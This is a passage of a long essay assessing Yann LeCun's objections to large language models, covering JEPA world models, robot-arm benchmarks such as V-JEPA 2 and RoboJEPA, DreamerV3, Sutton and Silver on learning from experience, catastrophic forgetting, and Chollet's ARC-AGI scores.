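Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database and remove the old one. The kind of planner LeCun proposes would consider deleting the old database first, predict that the records would be lost, and reject the plan. An LLM, on his account, issues whatever command its training has made likely at that point. That command will usually be right, because the LLM learned from the work of programmers who copied their records before deleting them, but it could do damage in an unfamiliar situation where the usual order is wrong. LeCun argues that people can plan in situations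 they have never faced, while a pure LLM needs training for every situation it may meet.

LeCun used to make part of this objection in terms of computation. In Shaastra's interview *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), he said that an LLM gives its output after a fixed number of computational steps, whereas reasoning takes more steps when the problem is harder. The number of steps is fixed for a single token, but a model that writes out a chain of thought first can take more steps on a harder problem. OpenAI had released its first model trained to reason at length only a month before the interview, and such models have since become standard.

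His more recent version allows for this. He tells Manyika that a system that produces many candidate answers and uses a second network to pick the best is doing a "very primitive" kind of search, and is no longer a pure LLM. He thinks searching through strings of words is a poor substitute for searching among abstract, continuous representations of the situation, where an algorithm can improve a plan by small adjustments. He may be right about efficiency, but the one-model bet doesn't require a pure LLM. If a company gets good plans by having an LLM write several and the same or another LLM choose among them, most of the product's intelligence still comes from LLMs.

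There is also evidence that an LLM can look ahead without any added search. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model usually completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that the network's internal activity already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. A system that considered only the next word would not look for a rhyme until it reached the end of the second line.

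When they then suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme. The chosen ending was therefore shaping the words that came before it. So a model trained to predict the next token can consider more than the next token. Its training rewards looking ahead, because the middle of a line is easier to predict if the model has worked out that the line is heading for "rabbit".

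This planning covers only one line of verse, though, and its consequences are easy to predict because the model alone produces them. An agent moving a database has to predict what other software will do, which is much closer to what LeCun has in mind.

LLMs can learn some of that as well. In 2025 researchers at Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, released Code World Model, an LLM with 32 billion parameters. They trained it partly on records of running programs, which show the values of a program's variables after each line of code. Learning to continue such a record means learning to predict the next state from the current state and an action. This fits LeCun's definition, except that the states and actions are text. Developers now train agents on records of whole tasks, which have the same form. However, they often leave the environment's responses out of the error calculation,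 so the model learns which action to take without having to predict what will happen next. LeCun's complaint has some force against models trained this way, but the problem is how they are trained, which developers could change without giving up LLMs.

The remaining part of this objection is mostly about the physical world. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, Nam (2026) summarises LeCun's position in Seoul as the claim that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. The word "reliably" makes this a question of degree, which is easier to defend and to test than a flat denial.

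### Why video is harder than text

LeCun came to this last objection through his own work. He spent at least ten years trying to train systems to predict video, hoping they would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He still believes that "if we can do video, we can do everything." But to his surprise, prediction worked far better on text.

His explanation begins with the number of possible outcomes. An LLM only has to assign a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, because even a small colour image, 256 pixels square with 256 levels for each colour, has about 10 to the power of 473,000 possible versions. A network that predicts a single frame instead has a different problem. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the guess with the smallest average squared error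 shows a faint ball in both places, even though the real ball will be in only one of them.

The number of possible outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because a novel of 95,000 tokens has about as many possible versions as that small image. An LLM handles this by assigning probabilities to one token at a time rather than to whole novels. Developers can treat images the same way, by cutting each frame into small squares, turning the squares into tokens and predicting them in order. LeCun describes this method as an attempt to "tokenize the world" and says that it doesn't work very well.

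His reason is that most of the detail in a video does not follow from anything the camera has already recorded. When a car drives past a tree, its position a second from now is fairly predictable, but the flutter of each leaf isn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frame has 990 tokens showing leaves and 10 showing the car. Each leaf token has a loss of 3.0 that no amount of learning can remove. A model that learns how cars move understands the scene much better and cuts the loss on each car token from 2.0 to 0.5, but the average loss falls only from 2.990 to 2.975, or half a per cent. The training signal for learning about cars is therefore very weak, and a larger network may spend much of its extra capacity on modelling the leaves.

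LeCun wants models to stop predicting the detail. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules, and he wants a network to discover similar simplifications itself. His design, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the next state and leaves out whatever can't be predicted. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero said in a study posted on 29 October that a small model with suitable training data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size.

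This seems to be his best argument, but it has limits. The pressure to learn useful facts is also weak in text, and a great deal of computation overcame that. More computation might also overcome the problem of the leaves, though nobody knows how much it would take. Developers have also found ways to avoid predicting raw images one token at a time. Diffusion models, which many image and video generators use, start from visual noise and remove it in small steps, so they can produce one sharp outcome instead of an average of several. However, making a plausible video is easier than predicting what will actually happen, since a video of the ball rolling left can look realistic even if the real ball rolls right.

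Many LLMs that accept images avoid the problem differently. They take in the picture but learn to predict only the words that go with it, so they don't have to predict the leaves. But they then learn about the physical world mainly through what people thought worth writing down, so LeCun's complaint about text applies to them too. Someone captioning a video of a woman pouring tea will probably write that she is pouring tea, but not how far she tilted the pot.

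### After the mathematics results

Peyré (2026), in *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, lists three events from the autumn: OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids; its October release; and Anthropic's proof on 20 November of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Six days after the October release, LeCun said in Seoul that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

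This is a large exception, because LeCun grants that systems built on next-token prediction can go beyond their training text in coding and mathematics. He tells Manyika that a system can grade its own programs and proofs, which suggests why the exception covers these two fields. This explanation is more convincing than the one he gave in Seoul, that both fields involve predictable sequences. The symbols and rules of a proof are fixed, but that doesn't make the proof predictable, and the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for more than 160 years.

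Results in mathematics also affect his objections differently. The argument from compounding error applies to every next-token predictor, whatever its training data, so it fails as a general law now that models produce machine-checked proofs after millions of tokens. The claim that such predictors can't plan is also much weaker than it was, at least where each step has an exact and knowable result. Proofs are an ideal case because a valid step has the same consequence every time, with no unpredictable details like the movement of leaves.

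The data argument applies only to models trained on text alone. Mathematics hardly bears on it, because proving a theorem about primes doesn't require having seen a ball roll. The difficulty with continuous signals applies to any system that learns by predicting raw video, sound or sensor readings token by token, so it is the most serious problem for companies that hope to extend the same method to the physical world. It matters much less for a coding agent or an assistant that sends invoices.

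On 30 November, ten days after the Riemann proof, Sina (新浪网) was still reporting LeCun's view that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by training on text". He may well be right, but his argument is against models trained only on text, which the leading companies no longer build.

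## The modular alternative and its results so far

LeCun described what he would build instead in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), five months before ChatGPT came out. He proposed a modular architecture, a system of separate parts that do different jobs. One part, the world model, takes up more than half of the paper's main text, according to an outside summary, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*.

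### Six modules at a road junction

A shorter account from the same year, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists six modules. It mentions a driver who slows down before a junction in case another car ignores the stop sign. The driver's decision can be traced through the whole design.

The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, here crossing the junction. Perception turns the camera images into an estimate of the current state, such as the car's speed and the position of a second car coming from the left. The actor proposes actions, such as holding speed or braking gently. The world model predicts more than one future for each proposed action, because the other driver may or may not stop. The cost module gives each future a single number for how bad it would be. Short-term memory keeps track of the states and costs.

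The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost measures immediate harm, such as damage to the car. Designers fix it, and training can't change it. The critic is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the other car has a 2 per cent chance of not stopping, that a collision has a cost of 1,000, and that braking avoids the collision but has a cost of 5 for lost time. Holding speed then has an expected cost of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, compared with 5 for braking, so the actor selects braking. The car carries out the first moment of that plan, takes in new images and repeats the cycle. It can make this choice at a junction unlike any in its training data, as long as the world model correctly predicts what other cars will do.

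LeCun's actor could compare two options and also fine-tune how hard to brake. Planning every movement this way would be slow, so the design also has a fast mode, in which the actor responds directly to the output of perception. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* traces the two modes to Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking.

Much of this design was a sketch, and Meta AI acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to train the critic, build the configurator or use the memory. The robot systems that LeCun's colleagues have built since then don't fill those gaps, and their results test about half of the design. The robots have perception, a world model and a search over possible actions, but their cost function is just the distance between the predicted state and a picture of the goal that a person supplies.

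### Predicting a summary

LeCun's method for training the world model is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. A network called an encoder turns a piece of video into a list of numbers, its summary. A second network, the predictor, takes the summary of the present and tries to produce the summary of what comes next. In the version used for planning, it also receives the action:

$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

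Here x is the video so far, y is what comes next, a is the action, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. An LLM has to predict a token that somebody else wrote, but a JEPA produces its own target, E(y), so its encoder can reduce the error by leaving out whatever is hard to predict.

The system can also predict perfectly without learning anything, if the encoder gives every video the same summary, such as a list of zeros. Researchers call this collapse, and they have several ways of preventing it. One method from the 2022 design requires each number in the summary to vary by a minimum amount from video to video, and the different numbers to be as independent as possible. Another takes the prediction target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which works in practice although the theory behind it is limited. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the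 network unless its summaries form a bell curve in every direction. The program checks this along 1,024 random directions, and a constant summary fails the check.

The same requirement is why JEPA may help with the fluttering leaves from the previous section. Suppose the summary can hold only one number, which must have a variance of 1. If it records the position of a passing car, and the predictor can account for 95 per cent of the variation, the average error is 0.05. If it records the flutter of a leaf, which nothing in the video predicts, the average error is 1. Training therefore favours recording the car's position, however many leaves there are.

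But the easiest things to predict aren't always the most important. A parked lorry is much more predictable than a child who might run out from behind it. The 2022 design addresses this with an extra variable that represents whatever the present leaves open, so changing it produces different predicted futures. The main robot systems so far omit this variable and predict a single next state. They could therefore still average two outcomes, as with the ball that might roll left or right, but they would average summaries instead of pictures. A probabilistic JEPA exists, but according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

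The case for predicting summaries instead of images is stronger. *LaLa-World* (2026) compared the two using the same image encoder, language instructions and training data. The model that predicted summaries planned better than the one that generated images, and both its training and its planning took less compute. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) adds some theoretical support by proving that, under certain conditions, the encoder recovers the true variables behind its inputs, up to a rotation. However, the proof assumes that those variables drift randomly around an average, which poorly describes events such as a cup falling off a table.

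### Robot arms in two laboratories

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped build at Meta, was the first large test on real robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, including failures. Without further training, they ran the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings.

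The system uses a photograph as its goal, plans by the kind of search LeCun recommends, and searches again after each movement. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the two laboratories with ten trials in each. Octo, the comparison system, learned to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
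| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

This is impressive for a system trained on 62 hours of robot data and tested in unfamiliar rooms. But for the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, so the system didn't have to work out that it should grasp the cup before moving it. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Octo is a small model that learned mainly from robot recordings, so beating it is weak evidence that the system would beat controllers built on large pre-trained models.

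Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a model that generates video, to the same job. It took four minutes to choose each movement and never grasped the cup. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though it evaluated ten times as many possibilities in each round. That is a large practical advantage for summaries, but 16 seconds is still a long time for one arm movement.

The amount of training data is a problem for LeCun's comparison with children. The four-year-old in his example has been awake for 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than 60 times as much video, yet it failed to grasp the box three times out of four. The child has also been able to handle objects, not just watch them. But learning from video with a JEPA hasn't so far come close to a child's efficiency, and the original complaint against LLMs was that they learn less efficiently than children.

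V-JEPA 2 can also serve as a component of an LLM. A language model connected to V-JEPA 2's encoder set records among models of about 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests. A company committed to the one-model bet could adopt JEPA this way without giving up its LLM.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known success for world models came from a different line of research. In *Nature* in 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues described DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. A player must gather wood, make tools, mine stone, smelt iron and make an iron pickaxe before digging for a diamond. The system had about 200 million parameters for this task, and it earned a reward the first time it obtained each of twelve items along the way.

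DreamerV3 learns a world model from its own play, then trains an actor and a critic on sequences that the world model imagines. In that respect it is closer to LeCun's 2022 design than V-JEPA 2, which has no critic. It practised in Minecraft for 100 million steps, or 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second. The researchers made blocks break faster than in the ordinary game. Every agent they trained found at least one diamond, though not in every attempt.

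So an agent can learn a long chain of actions largely from imagined practice, even when the final reward is rare. But what it learns in one world may not help it in another. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, but they trained new networks for new problems, and the network that found diamonds was trained only on Minecraft. DreamerV3 is a general method in Sutton's sense, but each training run produces a specialized network.

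Dreamer also doesn't support LeCun's view that predicting images is a mistake, because its world model learns partly by reconstructing the game's images. A successor, Dreamer 4, later obtained diamonds after learning only from recorded play. This avoids the 58 days of trial and error in the game but requires many recordings of people playing.

### What AMI Labs has published

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, and had no product as of early June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). On its website, the company lists industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare among its intended uses. Its early publications are hard to separate from work its researchers did elsewhere. LeWorldModel, for instance, gives LeCun's affiliation as New York University.

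LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than a rival built on a large pre-trained image encoder, and performs about as well as that rival on simple simulated tasks. Maes and colleagues say it can plan only over short horizons.

In *LeMario*, Benjamin Bai (2026) ran into that limit when he rebuilt the system for Super Mario Bros. His model predicted the game well, even in recordings it hadn't trained on, and could steer Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal. But when the goal was farther away, it couldn't reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle. One likely reason is that the distance between two pictures is a poor guide to progress. A player may have to back away from a pipe to jump over it, which temporarily makes the screen look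 less like the goal.

The first paper clearly from AMI came out in October and addresses this problem. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead and in less detail than the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. Its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which chooses the actual movements.

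One test of hierarchical planning used a simulated four-legged "ant" that has to find its way through a maze. A three-level system succeeded 73 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a single-level one, and used less computation for planning. The higher levels kept information about the ant's position and dropped information about its legs, as LeCun predicted a hierarchy would, although no one had programmed them to do so. Three-level systems with a separate summary for each level succeeded almost twice as often as those whose levels shared one.

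Adding levels did not always help as much as the jump from 18 to 73 per cent suggests. A fourth level lowered the score to 63 per cent. On a block-pushing task, three levels did poorly, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. The higher levels discarded much detail only where some things in the scene changed much faster than others, as an ant's legs do compared with its position. In the manipulation tasks, where speeds differed little, they discarded little. The method also improved plans in tests on recordings from real robot arms, but the researchers did not run it on a robot.

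Top-down planning has a further weakness. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up from November, points out that if an upper level chooses a bad subgoal, every level below it works towards the wrong thing. LeCun nevertheless expects the industry to recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, but AMI's published results fall far short of compelling that recognition.

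### Robots that start from a language model

Many robotics groups have taken the opposite approach. They take a vision-language model, an LLM that also accepts images, and train it further on robot recordings until it outputs movements. The resulting vision-language-action model retains what the original learned from the web, such as what a mug looks like, and users can tell it what to do in words. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported in 2025 that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

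In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) compared their own JEPA with two such models, π0.5 and the earlier π0-FAST, on a real robot arm. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) credits RoboJEPA to AMI, but the team did the work at Meta. One of the team's leaders has since joined AMI. The figures are percentages of successful attempts.

| Task | π0-FAST | π0.5 | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters |
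|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 22 | 5 | 67 |
| Lift an object | 12 | 0 | 50 |
| Pick and place | 40 | 53 | 27 |

Neither approach was better overall. Zholus and colleagues caution that the comparison is loose, because the language-based models received instructions in words while RoboJEPA received a photograph of the finished job. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the recordings used for its final training. If so, the model could probably perform the movement but didn't connect it with the word. RoboJEPA avoids that problem, but someone first has to arrange the objects as they should end up and photograph them, which is impractical for a job like tidying a kitchen. It also needed several graphics processors and several seconds to make each plan. Both models it was compared with dated from the first half of 2025.

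These results support LeCun's more careful claim about reliability, but not the blanket claim that systems descended from language models fail in the physical world. A model that completes about half of its pick-and-place attempts has learned something about objects. LeCun's own approach wouldn't be reliable enough for a factory either, since its best figure in this comparison is 67 per cent, for grasping.

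RoboJEPA's errors also changed predictably with scale. The team trained versions from 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. A curve fitted to the models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion versions. With more computation, models in simulation learned first to move the arm to a point, then to do so while holding something, then to get round an obstacle, and finally to push an object towards a target. The last ability took about 100 times the computation of the first.

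This closely resembles the history of LLMs, and it weakens the idea that a better architecture removes the need for scale. The fit also suggests that RoboJEPA is already close to the lowest error it can reach with its present data and training. For tasks that required looking further ahead, adding parameters did not reliably help until the team trained the models on longer runs of their own predictions. Before that, a model with 300 million parameters could beat one with a billion.

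### The teenager and the robotaxi

LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while driverless cars need enormous amounts of training. In 2022 he added that even the best of them drove less reliably than people. The first point still holds, but the second is now much weaker. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The analysis is Waymo's own and covers the places where its cars operate.

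The gap in experience is still large. Transformer put Waymo's total at more than 200 million miles on real roads, plus billions in simulation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the real miles alone take 8 million hours, or 400,000 times the teenager's 20. But a sixteen-year-old has already spent about 93,000 waking hours learning how objects and people move, and counting those hours lowers the ratio to about 86. LeCun would count them, since he explains the 20 hours by saying that the teenager already has a world model. A company also has to train its system only once, because it can copy the result into every car, whereas every teenager has to learn separately.

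Waymo's failures fit his argument better than its average performance does. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept running on city streets. A new driver who had never seen a rolling roadblock would probably guess what the patrol cars were doing. A driving system doesn't learn this very well from millions of miles of ordinary traffic, because such events are rare.

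Waymo's results provide little evidence about LLMs, because its cars run on a system built for driving, not a chatbot's model. They do show that a machine can become very good at a physical skill without learning it as efficiently as a person. Waymo had enough cars and money to make up for inefficient learning. Developers of household robots may not be able to do the same, because they have no comparable fleet to learn from.

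### Worlds that only look right

The term "world model" also covers systems that generate scenes a user can explore, such as Google's Genie 3. These systems predict appearances, so they can be wrong about anything that isn't visible. World Labs, the company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has said that the output of Genie 3 and of its own real-time model is limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is", as quoted in Transformer, and that a city that looks flawless from above can fall apart when someone tries to drive through it. On its *Research & Insights* page, World Labs announces a newer model, Atlas, released in November, which can reconstruct scenes as well as generate them.

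A planner needs information that a picture may not show, such as whether a box is full or a door is locked. JEPA's summaries can also lack this information, because an encoder that learns from video can only summarise what the video contains, and a full box looks the same as an empty one until somebody lifts it.

More data would help, but it is hard to get. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". The next step up would take far more video, ideally of ordinary tasks filmed from the point of view of the person doing them. Such video is much scarcer online than text, so startups now pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

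## Critics who say the model must learn from experience

Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks a machine should learn from the results of its own actions rather than by imitating people. Videos of people cooking and doing laundry would only give a model more human behaviour to imitate. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, objects to how people measure progress. He holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system gains new skills, so a model with many skills may still not be very intelligent. Both men doubt that an LLM can learn what its developers never taught it, partly because its weights stop changing once the company releases it.

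### What Sutton means by surprise

In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that LLMs can predict what a person would say but can't "predict what will happen". Their training text shows what somebody did in a situation and implies that the model should do the same. He also denied that LLMs have goals. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal, Sutton replied that it doesn't change the world, since the tokens arrive whether or not the model predicts them. Without a goal, no answer is better than any other, so a model in ordinary use can't find out that it gave a bad answer.

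In reinforcement learning, surprise is a number. The learner keeps a running estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from its present situation. After each step it calculates

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, r is any reward received on the way, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Sutton's example is the founder of a start-up, whose payoff may be ten years away. Suppose, with invented figures, that she puts her chance of success at 5 per cent, and then a large customer signs up and raises it to 8. She hasn't sold the company, so r is zero, but δ is about 0.03. This positive error strengthens whatever she did to win the customer. If everything goes as expected, δ is about zero and she changes nothing.

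A deployed LLM doesn't make this calculation. As Patel pointed out, it can give a sensible answer if someone asks what a user will probably say next. But if the user says something else, the model's weights don't change, so it will make the same prediction in its next conversation.

This describes a model fresh from pre-training quite well. Patel replied that developers already add reinforcement learning, and that a model good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad must have had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where a system can calculate the consequences of a step, but said that a system has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. Coding agents fall between these cases. They train by running programs and seeing what fails, so some commercial models now do learn from consequences, but Sutton's better point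 is that this trial and error ends when training does.

Patel also asked why experience couldn't build on an LLM. Sutton conceded that human knowledge doesn't have to be a bad starting point in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this was because researchers get locked into it. His best precedent is AlphaZero, which became stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo without the human games AlphaGo had learned from. The mathematics results of autumn 2026 are a precedent for the other side, because the models behind them began by imitating human text and went on to prove things that no human had.

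### Silver's programme

Earlier in 2025, Sutton had written a more constructive account, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that the best human data will soon run out. They also think human raters limit what a model can learn, because they can't reward a good idea unless they recognise it as good. DeepMind's AlphaProof shows how experience can add to human data. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

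Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measured results. One example is a health assistant connected to its user's wearable devices. Its reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels, and a separate network would choose the combination to suit a goal such as getting fitter. If that network began to reward the wrong thing, the user's reports of satisfaction would correct it.

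However, one person supplies very little experience. Suppose the assistant is testing which of two bedtime routines suits its user better. One routine gives her an average of 10 more minutes of sleep a night, and her nightly sleep has a standard deviation of an hour. After six months, with 90 nights of each routine, the standard error of the comparison is 60 × √(2/90), or about 9 minutes, which is almost as large as the difference itself. A useful assistant therefore has to start with a lot of knowledge about sleep, and text is the obvious source. Silver and Sutton's position is compatible with this. They believe that today's technology "already provides a sufficiently powerful foundation" if developers choose the right algorithms, which is a more favorable view of LLMs than Sutton gave in the interview.

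Silver has since taken a stricter position with his London company, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia, which invested in the company, describe a "superlearner" that will discover everything for itself, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation." Lightspeed, another investor, says in *Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will gain its knowledge by interacting with engineering environments. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and by September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, four of them Silver's former colleagues at Google DeepMind, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) fund has also backed the company.

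This goes further than most of Silver's own precedents. AlphaProof began with human proofs. AlphaZero did learn entirely from self-play, but the rules of chess gave it a perfect simulator and a clear result for every game. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents never moved from closed games to open-ended problems. LLMs did much better on those because human text already covered an enormous range of tasks. Ineffable will have to build environments rich enough to replace that text, which nobody has done.

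### Why companies freeze the weights

Developers could let a model keep training while people use it, but they have practical reasons not to. Millions of users share the same weights, so a correction from one user would change the model for everyone. If each user had a separate copy, each copy of a trillion-parameter model would take up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. And if the weights kept changing, the model in use would soon differ from the one the company had tested for safety.

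Learning from experience also faces a technical obstacle called catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. Suppose an assistant is learning how many hours to keep free for travel around a meeting. Its estimate is the sum of two weights, one that applies to every meeting and one that applies only to in-person meetings. Both start at 0. In-person meetings need two hours, so training on them raises each weight to 1. The user then has a run of online meetings, which need no travel. Only the first weight applies to these, so training lowers it to 0. The assistant is now right about online meetings but keeps only one hour free for in-person meetings, although no example showed that travel had become quicker.

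The assistant could have learned both lessons, since weights of 0 and 2 would have given the right answer in every case. Training didn't find these weights because each update used only the current examples. If the developer then alternates between the two kinds of meeting during training, the answer for meetings in person rises to 1.5 hours, then 1.75, and approaches 2. Mixing in old material like this is a standard remedy, but for an LLM it can mean repeating a lot of old training with each new lesson.

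The damage in a real language model can be severe. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71 per cent when they trained a small add-on instead. Their own method updates only the few memory slots that the model uses far more for the new facts than for other text. With this method, the model learned as much and its score fell by 11 per cent.

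Training new knowledge into a model is also surprisingly hard. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT (also in 2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter model questions about passages that were not in its prompt. It got 32.7 per cent right before any training on the passages, and 33.5 per cent after training on their text. It got 47 per cent after it had learned through reinforcement learning to write useful study notes and then trained on those notes. But as it trained on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

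Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. His proposed cure draws on continual backpropagation, an algorithm that regularly resets a small share of a network's least useful units. He and his colleagues designed it for a related problem: networks that train for a long time lose their ability to learn anything new. He has not yet shown that the same ideas stop a large model from forgetting what it knows.

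### An assistant in its sixth month

For now, developers work around the model's frozen weights. If an assistant works for a freelance photographer for six months, and her emails, invoices and the assistant's own actions come to 20,000 tokens a day, it will process about 3.6 million tokens.

The simplest substitute for learning is to keep everything in the context window. A model can pick up a lot from the text there, such as the fact that its user always shortens its emails before sending them. But she would fill a million-token window in 50 days, and the scaffold would then have to drop older material or summarize it.

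Notes and memory files have no such time limit. A note such as "Send the magazine's invoices to accounts, not to the editor" fits on one line, and the user can read and correct it. Notes are arguably better than weights for storing facts and stated preferences, but worse for storing judgement. After six months, a good human assistant would have a sense of which jobs will take longer than expected, but might not be able to explain why. A model's notes contain only what it could put into words and selected to record at the time.

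Retrieval, in which software searches old material and puts the relevant parts into the prompt, keeps the originals. No single email records how long she takes to edit a wedding, but an agent that can write code could collect the dates from forty past jobs and work out an average. This works only if the assistant identifies that there is something to look up. If a new client's vague first message resembles one from a client who never paid, a person might feel uneasy at once, but the assistant would have to start a search to find the resemblance.

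Periodic retraining does change the weights. If the assistant has handled her accounting software badly, the next version of the model may be much better at it, since the company can train it on that program. But she may wait months for that version, and training on the software won't teach it anything about her. Even if she let the company use her data, her 3.6 million tokens would make up less than a five-millionth of a 20-trillion-token training set.

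Sutton would say he expected this. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, including what this photographer's clients are like. He told Patel that in a system that learned continually, such information "just goes into the weights". Continual learning would help most with judgement and practised skill. For invoices and reminders, the assistant mostly has to learn facts and preferences, so notes and retrieval may be enough.

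### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet's tests deal with learning over minutes instead of months. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, his paper of 2019, he argued that skill alone says little about intelligence because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or enough training data. What counts is how much a system gets out of what it has. In simplified form,

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

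If two systems play a new card game equally well, but one has practised for 20 hands and the other for 20 million, the first is far more intelligent in this sense.

Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output. In a made-up example, every input has several blue shapes, and the output keeps only the one with a hole and colours it red. The solver then has to produce the whole output grid for a new input. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much. Finding the rules takes only basic ideas such as shape, number and symmetry.

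LLMs that answered straight away did badly on version 1, whatever their size. Scores rose sharply when developers trained models to reason before answering. The table gives scores as percentages. The 2026 model scores come from the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The competition scores come from the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

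| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 5 | – |
| Early version of OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | 76 to 88 | – |
| Competition winner, 2025 | – | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| GPT-6, September 2026 | 98.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 |
| Competition winner, 2026 | – | 91.3 |

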